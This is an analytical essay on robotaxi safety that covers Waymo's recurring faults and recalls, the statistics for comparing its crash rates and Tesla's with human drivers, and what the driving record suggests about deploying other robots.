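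In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked it. The police were running a traffic break, in which officers put on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, usually to let a crew clear debris or a crash ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, and he stayed behind the police. Traffic breaks may have been rare in Waymo's data, but a driver who has never seen one can still follow a general rule of slowing down behind police cars that are moving oddly.

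California then imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, and Waymo began its nationwide pause. The DMV noted that the new incidents happened after corrective action for those in May. On 19 November Waymo filed a recall for the closed-lane fault. The recall appears to cover all 4,488 of its driverless cars, including both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

Waymo reported nearly as many cases of cars driving into closed lanes after the June fix as before it. Its first filing lists 13 entries over 38 days in April and May, and its second lists 11 incidents over 40 days in October and November. The counts aren't perfectly comparable, because Waymo mentioned "other events" in the spring that it didn't list, and it may have defined incidents differently in the autumn. Its fleet had also grown, so the fix may have lowered the rate per freeway mile, but Waymo hasn't published the mileage needed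 to check.

Hawkins said on 23 November that Waymo had already updated its fleet to address the freeway problems, but this appears to be a mistake. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the completed update was for a different fault, and that Waymo was still working on the problem with closed lanes. Rivers had found no remedy for that problem as of 30 November.

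The completed update was for Waymo's second recall, filed on 19 November, which concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a secondary account on a car-enthusiast site, describes the crash that led to the recall. On 8 May 2026 a Waymo stopped at a junction when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

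If that account is right, the car's response depended on continuing to see the officer, whereas a human driver would remember the instruction. Engineers could easily test for this by blocking a car's view of an officer after the signal to stop. Uber's car in Tempe had a related weakness, because its software discarded a pedestrian's past positions whenever it reclassified her. Waymo began sending out its update in mid-September, more than four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

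### Why faults come back

Recurrence means a company's cars again make an error in a situation they should already handle. The Waymo cases differ in how this happened.

A **regression** occurs when a new release breaks something that worked before. The August 2025 release is the clearest example, because Waymo's filing covers only software from that release until the November fix. The construction-zone recall covers software going back to March 2022, so that fault was not new. The cars had probably never handled certain closures reliably, and freeway driving exposed this.

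A **fix that is too narrow** corrects the known trigger but leaves a more general weakness. After the April entries, Waymo improved how its cars responded to planned closures in Phoenix. A month later, its cars in another region drove between cones. Both events involved freeway construction, but better warnings about closed ramps in Phoenix may have done little to help cars approaching cones elsewhere.

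A **new variant** leads to the same bad outcome through a different cause, as in the school-bus violation of January 2026. Even a perfect software fix in November would not have stopped the car from following the agent's wrong answer.

| Earlier fault | What the company changed | Later failure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older releases sometimes passed school buses in Atlanta | Prediction software, for other purposes | More cars pass stopped school buses in autumn 2025 | Regression |
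| Cars calculate that they are holding up a school bus | Priority given to staying stopped | A remote agent wrongly tells a car that the bus has no active signals | New variant |
| Cars pass ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Awareness of freeway closures and response to them | Cars drive between cones in the Bay Area | Fix too narrow |
| Cars enter freeway construction zones in May | Recognition, priorities and speed | Cars enter closed lanes in October and November | Uncertain |

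The last row is uncertain because the accounts of the new recall don't give a cause. The Straits Times reports only that the entries arose in "unusual circumstances". The June remedy may have missed some layouts, or a later release may have undone part of it.

Each of these explanations calls for a different test. Log replay should catch regressions. To find out whether a fix is too narrow, engineers have to vary the cases that prompted it, for example by moving the cones or removing the warning sign. New variants are harder to anticipate because the fault may lie outside the software. For school buses, Waymo would have to test its agents and the question they are asked, as well as its cars. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. Asking them separately might prevent some errors,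 though the NTSB hasn't said that the wording caused this one.

Koopman's long-tail calculation assumed that each fix works perfectly for its own type of situation. That looks optimistic, because Waymo had to revisit its fixes for both school buses and construction zones, which are familiar categories. If types were defined narrowly enough for every fix to succeed, there would be an enormous number of them.

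### One error, many cars

Five cars made the same error in Phoenix on 19 April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so a scene that causes an error in one car can easily cause the same error in others (a **shared failure**).

Suppose seven cars reach the same badly marked lane closure one after another, and each has a 10% chance of driving in. If their errors are independent, the chance that all seven enter is one in ten million. If instead the software fails every time on one layout in ten and never on the others, the chance is 10%. An average of 0.7 cars enter per closure in both cases, but in the second case all the entries happen at one closure in ten.

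The danger to road workers therefore differs from what an average suggests. A crew that has just avoided one robotaxi has more reason to worry about the next, because it will probably misread the cones in the same way. Human drivers share errors too, as when one follows another past a stopped bus, but their perception varies more than that of robotaxis running the same software.

A count of failures is also less informative when several cars fail for the same reason. The 13 entries in the first filing happened on only three days. If they were independent, the true average for a similar period could plausibly be from about half to 1.7 times the observed number. If each day was a single event, the range widens to between about a fifth and nearly three times. Some of the cars on the same day may have entered different closures, which would narrow the range, but the filing doesn't give their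 locations. A fleet could easily go a month without an entry by chance and then have seven in an evening.

The power cut in San Francisco stopped many cars at once because they relied on the same remote staff. In the construction zones, cars could repeat the error even if all the remote staff were free.

Shared software also has a large benefit, because a company can update its whole fleet quickly. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days after identifying the school-bus fault, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. In principle a company could act faster still, by closing a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters a construction zone by mistake, so that other cars don't repeat the error. The company would have to notice the error within minutes, and the repeated entries on 19 April and 18 May suggest that Waymo either noticed too late or had no such measure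 in place.

### Did monitoring work, or was the public the test?

Waymo called its two November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The school-bus filing partly supports this. Waymo's monitoring detected an event that had brought no citation, its engineers noticed such events increasing, and they sent out a fix before anyone was hurt. Waymo also argues in the filing that a car driving past a bus could still detect and avoid children because all its sensors kept working.

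Austin's school district wrote in a letter that it could not let Waymo go on endangering its students "while it attempts to implement a fix", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district had asked the company to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it solved the problem.

No child was hurt in the 25 violations that Austin and Atlanta had reported by late November 2025, but this is limited evidence of safety. Even if each violation had carried an 11% risk of injury, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing no injuries in 25. The risk was probably much lower, since the cars could still brake for a child, but 25 violations are too few to show how much lower. In January 2026, a Waymo with working sensors struck a child who ran out near a school in Santa Monica.

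Some testing on the public is unavoidable for rare faults. Two months of supervised driving would probably have missed the school-bus error, and waiting for enough test miles to rule out every error of this size could take years. It is more useful to compare how Waymo responded once it had evidence of a fault. It restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area construction entries. The school-bus fault lasted eight weeks from the first known event to the completed fix, and the filing records no restriction on driving near schools during that time. If Waymo had accepted Austin's request, it would have lost several hours of service a day, including both rush hours. But the district was asking for a temporary limit on the ODD, and Waymo later used such limits in response to floods and freeway closures.

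Outsiders can also tell little from the filings about who found a fault first. Waymo reports that it discovered the school-bus problem internally, and the chronology makes this credible. However, NHTSA learned of the problem from the media, and Waymo decided on the recall on 2 December, the day after the Austin district released its videos. The internal review may already have been moving towards a recall. In the hand-signal case, monitoring did not catch the fault before a collision, and the recall came more than six months after that collision.

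The filings support Waymo's claim that it can find some faults in service before they cause injury, but a completed update doesn't prove that a fault is fixed. The school-bus violations continued after one update, and cars entered closed freeway lanes again about three months after another. NHTSA could test future fixes more directly by requiring companies to report how many stopped buses or closed lanes their cars encountered before and after an update, and how many they handled wrongly.

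## Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering closed lanes after supposed fixes, but the company's published crash rate is far below that of human drivers. That rate is stronger evidence about crashes with minor injuries, which are common enough to measure well, than about deaths, which are so rare that even the largest fleet has driven barely enough miles to support any conclusion.

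### How many miles a rare outcome needs

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If deaths happen independently at a true rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A rate above about 3/*n* would therefore produce no deaths less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the fleet's true rate is about 3/*n*.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this rule to American roads, which then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred test cars driving nonstop at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, so the report concluded that companies could not prove safety by test driving before release. Waymo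 now drives over four million miles a week and would cover it in about 16 months.

Driverless cars twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because they would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 22% chance of none. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were close to the human one, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough to expect about 96 deaths.

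Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By the site's figures, this would raise the 275 million miles by about 9%.

A bigger difficulty is that the formula treats all *n* miles as equally risky, although the software, cities and road types keep changing. A release that lasts six weeks might cover 24 million miles. If nobody dies, those miles alone give an upper bound of 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than ten times the human rate.

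Faults shared by many cars also violate the assumption that fatal crashes are independent. If each deadly fault killed one person in each of five cars before the company could react, *n* miles without a death would put an upper limit of 3/*n* on the rate of such faults, but 15/*n* on the rate of deaths. The distance required would rise from 275 million miles to nearly 1.4 billion.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

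Waymo publishes crash data for 271.3 million rider-only miles driven through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The comparison with human drivers includes crashes in which the Waymo made contact with something, regardless of who was at fault.

The crash counts can be calculated from the headline percentages and differences. If 55 fewer serious-injury crashes is a 94.8% reduction, human drivers would have had 58 and Waymo had three.

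| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals here come from the exact Poisson method and treat the human figures as known. A count of three crashes is compatible with a true average of 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is 85% below the human figure of 58. A normal approximation would give a range of −0.4 to 6.4, but a crash count can't be negative. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier mileage estimates for using that approximation with such low counts.

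The true number of serious crashes may be higher than three. Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. Even if ten unknown cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 78%.

The total also combines several years of software. Waymo replies that splitting the miles would make the results less certain, that researchers routinely pool versions when they study other safety features, and that recent miles dominate the total. Its previous update allows a partial check. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March, with 707 fewer injury crashes than expected. Subtracting those figures from the June ones leaves about 28 injury crashes in three months, against about 162 expected, and apparently no new serious ones, against eight expected. So the crash rate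 hasn't risen sharply in recent months, but a bad release that lasted a few weeks could still be hidden in the total. A release that doubled the rate of serious crashes for 24 million miles would be expected to cause about 0.5 of them instead of 0.3, a difference too small to detect.

Results for a single city can also be weak evidence. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have no serious crashes there about 15% of the time.

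### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on driverless cars from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding freeways. This rate is higher than RAND's partly because it counts every vehicle in each crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in that period. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

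The same human rate predicts about six fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so the published total allows for zero to three fatal crashes, excluding any Waymo has not yet classified. Zero or one would be good evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is below the human rate, but two or three would not be enough, because the upper bound would then be six or more.

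### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's method comes from its researchers' earlier papers, including Kusano and colleagues' peer-reviewed study (2025) of the company's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. To estimate the human crash rate, the researchers start with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where Waymo operates. They then limit the data to passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo's cars use, excluding freeways.

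The human crash rate used for comparison is based on the number of crashed vehicles rather than the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's record consists of its own cars' crashes, so it has to be compared with the rate per driver. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

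Drivers also leave many crashes unreported. The researchers use a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so they divide the reported injury rate by 0.68. They do not correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

Finally, they adjust for where Waymo drives within each city. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, it should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. The adjustment doesn't cover the time of day, because human mileage by hour isn't available. This may make Waymo look worse in the comparison, since crash rates are higher late at night and 41% of its police-reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers in the IIHS study.

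Insurance claims provide a benchmark that doesn't depend on anyone calling the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer. These figures imply that the newer cars had 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars, so newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. Claims also partly reflect fault, because people have more reason to claim against a driver who seems responsible.

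### Does an independent analysis agree?

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluations because so much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that anyone can check its work. It bases its crash counts on federal crash reports and publishes the identification number of each report it used, along with mileage by area.

The IIHS study is the best independent test so far. Teoh and his two colleagues removed duplicates from the federal data and read the narratives of the 977 incidents left. They excluded incidents that weren't crashes, happened on private property or occurred during manual driving, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 22% of these to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name.

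Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had (interval 60% to 75%). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers".

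The study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and the narratives. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which used an AI model to classify company narratives, found that they can mislead a reader. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way from the narratives. People may be harder to mislead, though they were reading much the same text.

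The San Francisco result also depends heavily on the benchmark. After correcting for unreported crashes, the IIHS figures imply about 1.9 human injury crashes per million miles there, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.7. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two sources almost agree. The San Francisco figures probably differ because the IIHS rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time. Those streets are more dangerous, so Waymo's choice is reasonable, but it has a large effect on the overall comparison because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,024 injury crashes expected from human drivers.

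### Empty cars and other objections

Robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. At most six of those 31 caused an injury, compared with at most 15 of the other 33. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury.

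Waymo replies that its injury count includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. The second point is persuasive, because the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. It is fair to count injuries avoided because a car was empty as a benefit of the service, but not as evidence of better driving.

The table below changes Waymo's injury comparison in three ways, each of which makes the result less favorable to the company. The row on empty cars assumes that their crashes injure people as often as crashes of occupied cars do.

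| Assumption | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported human crashes | 696 | 183 | 74% |
| IIHS rate for San Francisco | 626 | 183 | 71% |
| Empty cars treated as occupied | 1,024 | 254 | 75% |
| All three changes | 426 | 254 | 40% |

The last row understates Waymo's advantage, since people certainly leave some crashes unreported. These objections could therefore greatly reduce that advantage, but they probably can't eliminate it.

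Another objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says its comparison measures the effect of replacing the driving that happens now, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that allow a rough test, linking alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, distraction to 10% and fatigue to 2.5%, or 53.5% in total. If removing all three cut serious-injury crashes by the same share, human drivers would have had 27 instead of 58, and Waymo's three would still be 89% fewer.

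Professional drivers might be a better standard for a taxi service, but Waymo says public data on them are too limited. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco and found that automated cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as the human drivers. The study used figures from a state regulator, to which Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles at the time, far too few to measure the rate of serious injuries.

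The data don't show that cautious robotaxis get hit more often because they brake oddly. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, although chance could explain the second difference. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle.

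Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare with human drivers and plans to report them separately when it has enough. The figures above therefore provide no evidence that its cars are safe on freeways, where they kept entering construction zones.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off hours. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA (2026). Other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported that the child's injuries were minor.

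A crash rate can't show whether the car drove well in a particular crash. One way to judge that is to compare the car with an imagined human driver in the same position. In some of its research, Waymo uses a driver it calls "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and already looking at the hazard.

How automated cars compare with human drivers depends on when the comparison starts. In this hypothetical example, a child appears seven metres ahead, and every driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

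| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 20 mph | 0.2 seconds | Hits the child at about 6 mph |
| Attentive person | 20 mph | 0.7 seconds | Hits the child at about 19 mph |
| Attentive person who has already slowed down | 12 mph | 0.7 seconds | Stops about a metre short |

The software looks far better than a hypothetical human driver who starts at the car's speed. But a careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might already have slowed down, and could then avoid the collision despite reacting much later than the software.

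Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into this earlier part of the drive to determine whether the car had been cautious enough so close to a school at that hour. The agency also planned to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they obey speed limits there, and what the company did after the impact. Showing that a human driver would have hit the child harder would not answer any of these questions.

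### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's record is much shorter. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* reports that its robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles without an employee aboard between 22 January and 18 October 2026, two thirds of them in Austin. For one week they drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's cars did, but Waymo was still driving about seven times as many nationally, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). In December Tesla claimed ten million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that included supervised driving.

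In its safety report, Tesla says its driverless cars have injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance. The last comparison is almost no evidence that the cars are safer, since a fleet with the same collision rate as human drivers would have no such collision over that distance about 59% of the time.

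Tesla's injury count of zero doesn't cover the same events as Waymo's count. Tesla includes an injury only if its car made the first contact, so it left out a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and somebody went to hospital. Waymo would have counted that crash, because its method includes any injury in a crash that involved contact with its car. With that crash included, Tesla would have one injury crash against its estimate of 9.1 for human drivers. That would still be a good result if the estimate covers the same kinds of crash.

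The federal reports are less favorable. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Nineteen happened with safety monitors aboard, and the other 24 in driverless cars, over nearly two million miles to the end of September.

That is about 12 reported crashes per million driverless miles. Waymo had about 10 per million over its first 127 million miles, according to Dagens' *Tesla robotaxis crashing far more often than human drivers*. With a count of only 24, the difference could easily be due to chance. However, Waymo drove most of its miles before June 2025, while companies still had to report every trivial contact, so Tesla would probably compare worse under the same rules.

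There is no sign that Tesla's driverless crash rate got worse in August and September, though Motorhead describes the increase from three crashes a month to nine in August and six in September as a deterioration. Tesla had driven about 380,000 driverless miles by late July, according to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, and about 1.6 million more by the end of September. That works out at roughly 24 crashes per million miles in the first period and nine in the second. The crash counts are small, and the dates of the crash and mileage figures don't match exactly.

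Headlines that put Tesla's crash rate at several times the human rate also need caution. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs compares nine crashes in about 500,000 supervised miles with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. Federal reports include minor contacts that most people would never report, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, even after Jacobs allows for some underreporting.

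Tesla used to ask NHTSA to withhold its crash narratives, and outsiders could first read them in May 2026. The narratives show that remote staff had been driving some of the cars. One car was driven remotely up a kerb and into a metal fence, and another into a barricade at a construction site, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Motorhead now counts five such crashes. In at least four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. Because Tesla's record partly reflects remote human driving, it is a poor guide to how the company's software behaves in situations it can't resolve.

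### How a low crash rate can coexist with repeated failures

Most of Waymo's measured advantage comes from common kinds of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while Waymo had 15. That difference accounts for 46% of the 841 injury crashes Waymo avoided. A car can achieve much of this reduction by obeying traffic law, as in Waymo's fatal-crash reconstructions, without being especially good at handling unusual situations.

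Most failures in rare situations don't end in a collision, so they barely affect the average crash rate. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is in the way, or drives through an empty construction zone, adds nothing to the crash count. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The agency listed four incidents and no crashes, so the incidents would not appear in Tesla's injury record even if the allegation is true.

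Suppose a fleet illegally passes a school bus once every million miles, and one pass in 1,000 injures a child. That adds one injury per billion miles. Waymo's benchmark implies about 340 pedestrian-injury crashes per billion miles for human drivers, so crash statistics would not reveal the fault. A child would be injured about once every five years at Waymo's current four million miles a week, and about once a year with 20,000 cars each driving 50,000 miles a year.

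The low crash rate still matters when deciding how to respond to such a fault. Waymo estimates that its fleet avoids about 13 injury crashes a week. If a regulator barred Waymo from driving a quarter of its miles and human drivers drove them instead, that estimate implies about three more injury crashes a week. The fault in the invented example causes far fewer. This is a reason to restrict the service near schools rather than stop it entirely, but it doesn't excuse leaving the fault in place, since Waymo could repair it and keep its lower crash rate.

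## What the driving record can and cannot show about other robots

Weighing a rare fault against the crashes a fleet avoids, as in the school-bus example, requires a count of failures, a count of miles and a comparable rate for human drivers. All three are public for driverless cars. People predicting how robots will perform in warehouses, hospitals and homes therefore often start from the driving record, though they draw opposite conclusions from it.

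### How large the record is

Waymo had driven over 22.2 million rider-only miles by June 2024, according to The Verge Today, and 96 million a year later, according to EVMagz. By June 2026, the total on Waymo's safety page was 271.3 million. At an average of 15 mph, that is about 18 million hours, or roughly 2,000 years of continuous driving.

In a *Science Robotics* editorial, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025) gives figures for package-sorting machines made by Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

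| | Waymo's driverless cars | Ambi's sorting machines | Home cleaning robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the record | 271.3 million miles | Over 100 million packages | 55 million robots |
| Operating time | About 2,000 years | 22 years | Probably far more than Waymo's |
| Failures | Compulsory federal crash reports | A few dropped packages an hour, by Goldberg's account | No figure from Brooks |
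| Human rate for comparison | Published | No figure from Goldberg | No figure from Brooks |

Driving stands out among robot applications because it combines a large published mileage with compulsory crash reports and a human benchmark, in a setting where failures can kill. Cleaning robots have run for longer in total, since just one hour each would add up to three times Waymo's hours. Operators of drones or mining trucks may have long records too.

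A robot's failure rate is much easier to measure when its failures are common and minor. By Ambi's figures, each machine handles about 520 packages an hour. If "a few" drops an hour means three, a machine drops about one package in 170. In 24 hours of operation it would drop about 72, enough to measure the rate to within about 25%. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate of driverless cars to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Engineers should therefore be able to close the deployment gap for dropped packages far sooner than the gap for fatal crashes.

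### The hopeful argument

An optimist could argue from driving as follows:

1. Rare failures that testing missed show up in service.
2. Engineers can trace and fix them.
3. Until a fix is ready, the company can keep its robots away from the danger.
4. So the deployment gap narrows before the harm grows.

Service exposes failures that testing missed, but only when enough robots are in use and someone is watching them. Waymo's school-bus fault led to about one citation per two million miles, or one per 15 years of continuous driving. A fault that rare would have appeared once or twice in Ambi's 22 years, so a company with a small fleet could easily have one without knowing. Failures that don't end in a crash rarely appear in the federal data. The Verge Today gives the example of a Waymo that reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026.

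Autonomous driving has done best at tracing failures to their source, since Waymo could use its cars' logs to link school-bus violations to a single software release. It has done less well at fixing failures, since Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses and entering closed lanes after updates meant to stop them.

Restricting exposure works well for dangers that have a fixed location or can be forecast. Waymo could take its cars off freeways within a day, but it couldn't keep them out of Atlanta streets that flooded before any warning. Many dangers in a home have no fixed location and can't be forecast. A robot that slips on wet floors will encounter them in every house, though its maker could still switch off a risky function, such as carrying hot pans.

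Whether total harm grows also depends on how fast the fleet grows. Waymo drove about 74 million rider-only miles in the year to June 2025 and 175 million in the year to June 2026, so any kind of failure whose rate per mile fell by less than 58% happened more times in the later year. This is not a great worry for ordinary injury crashes, because human drivers would have had more of them over the same distance. But it matters for failures that human drivers probably rarely have, such as driving into a closed construction zone.

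### The cautious argument

The pessimistic argument from the same record goes like this:

1. Driverless cars looked competent years before they could handle rare cases.
2. Each further gain in reliability cost about as much work as the last.
3. Other robots face more varied tasks and have less data to learn from.
4. So a robot that does well in a demonstration today is probably still years from reliable service.

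Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a friend at what is now Waymo had taken him for a drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. The drive went perfectly, and he thought the product was nearly ready. He calls what followed a "march of nines", in which each step, such as from 90% reliability to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

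A perfect ride is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose Karpathy's covered 30 miles. By the same rule that gives 275 million miles for deaths, 30 miles without a failure are compatible with a failure every 10 miles. Waymo's human benchmark is one injury crash per 265,000 miles. Reaching that from one failure every 10 miles is a 26,500-fold improvement, or about 4.4 nines, which would take seven to eleven years at two or three nines every five years. This fits the history fairly well, since Waymo opened in Phoenix six years after the ride and was still in only a few cities after ten. The fit is partly luck, because 30 miles is a guess, not every failure injures somebody, and the pace is Karpathy's rough recollection of progress at a different company.

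His view that each nine takes the same amount of effort is also an impression, and it could be optimistic if the tail is heavy. Suppose the remaining hazard halves each time a fleet's total mileage doubles, because the types of situation still to be found keep getting rarer. Each nine then requires ten times the total mileage of the one before. Waymo's total grew about twelvefold in the two years to June 2026, so at that pace it would gain a nine roughly every 22 months. If a company's fleet stopped growing, each nine would take ten times as long as the last.

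### The shortage of robot data

Goldberg is concerned about the data robots learn from. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Robots need video matched with motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of in 2025 held about one year's worth. People had collected it by remotely operating robots to do tasks such as folding towels. At that rate, collecting a dataset as large as the vision-language model's would take 100,000 years.

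Goldberg doesn't offer this as a forecast, and the number depends heavily on how fast data collection grows. If the world's stock of robot data grew as fast as Waymo's driverless mileage has since 2024, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in a little over nine years. Nobody knows whether robots need that much data. Waymo reached its low crash rate with about 2,000 years of driverless driving, plus its supervised test miles.

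But Waymo had also simulated tens of billions of miles by early 2023, which at 15 mph would take on the order of 100,000 years to drive. Goldberg argues that robots that handle objects can't fill the gap this way. Simulation works well for robots that walk or fly, but gripping depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of soft materials, which engineers struggle to measure or model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. This problem seldom arises when simulating cars, because a car that is driving well touches only the road.

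As a remedy, Goldberg recommends copying Waymo by putting robots to work on narrow tasks, combining machine learning with conventional engineering, and using the data the robots collect to teach them related skills. Ambi moved from sorting packages to stacking them this way. Goldberg has a commercial interest in the approach, but it also follows from his argument, because a robot that does paid work can collect data without an operator guiding every movement.

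### Brooks's predictions

Brooks published a set of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by about 2017. The dates for eighteen of them had passed, and none of those eighteen had come true.

His own predictions have done better, though one may have been too cautious. He expected no major American city to have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032, but he concedes that Waymo had something that looked like one in San Francisco eight years early. He doesn't count this as a clear miss, because remote staff help the cars and the choice of stopping places is still more limited than with a human driver. That describes the service fairly, but he wrote only "driverless" in his 2018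 prediction, and most passengers would say that Waymo had met it.

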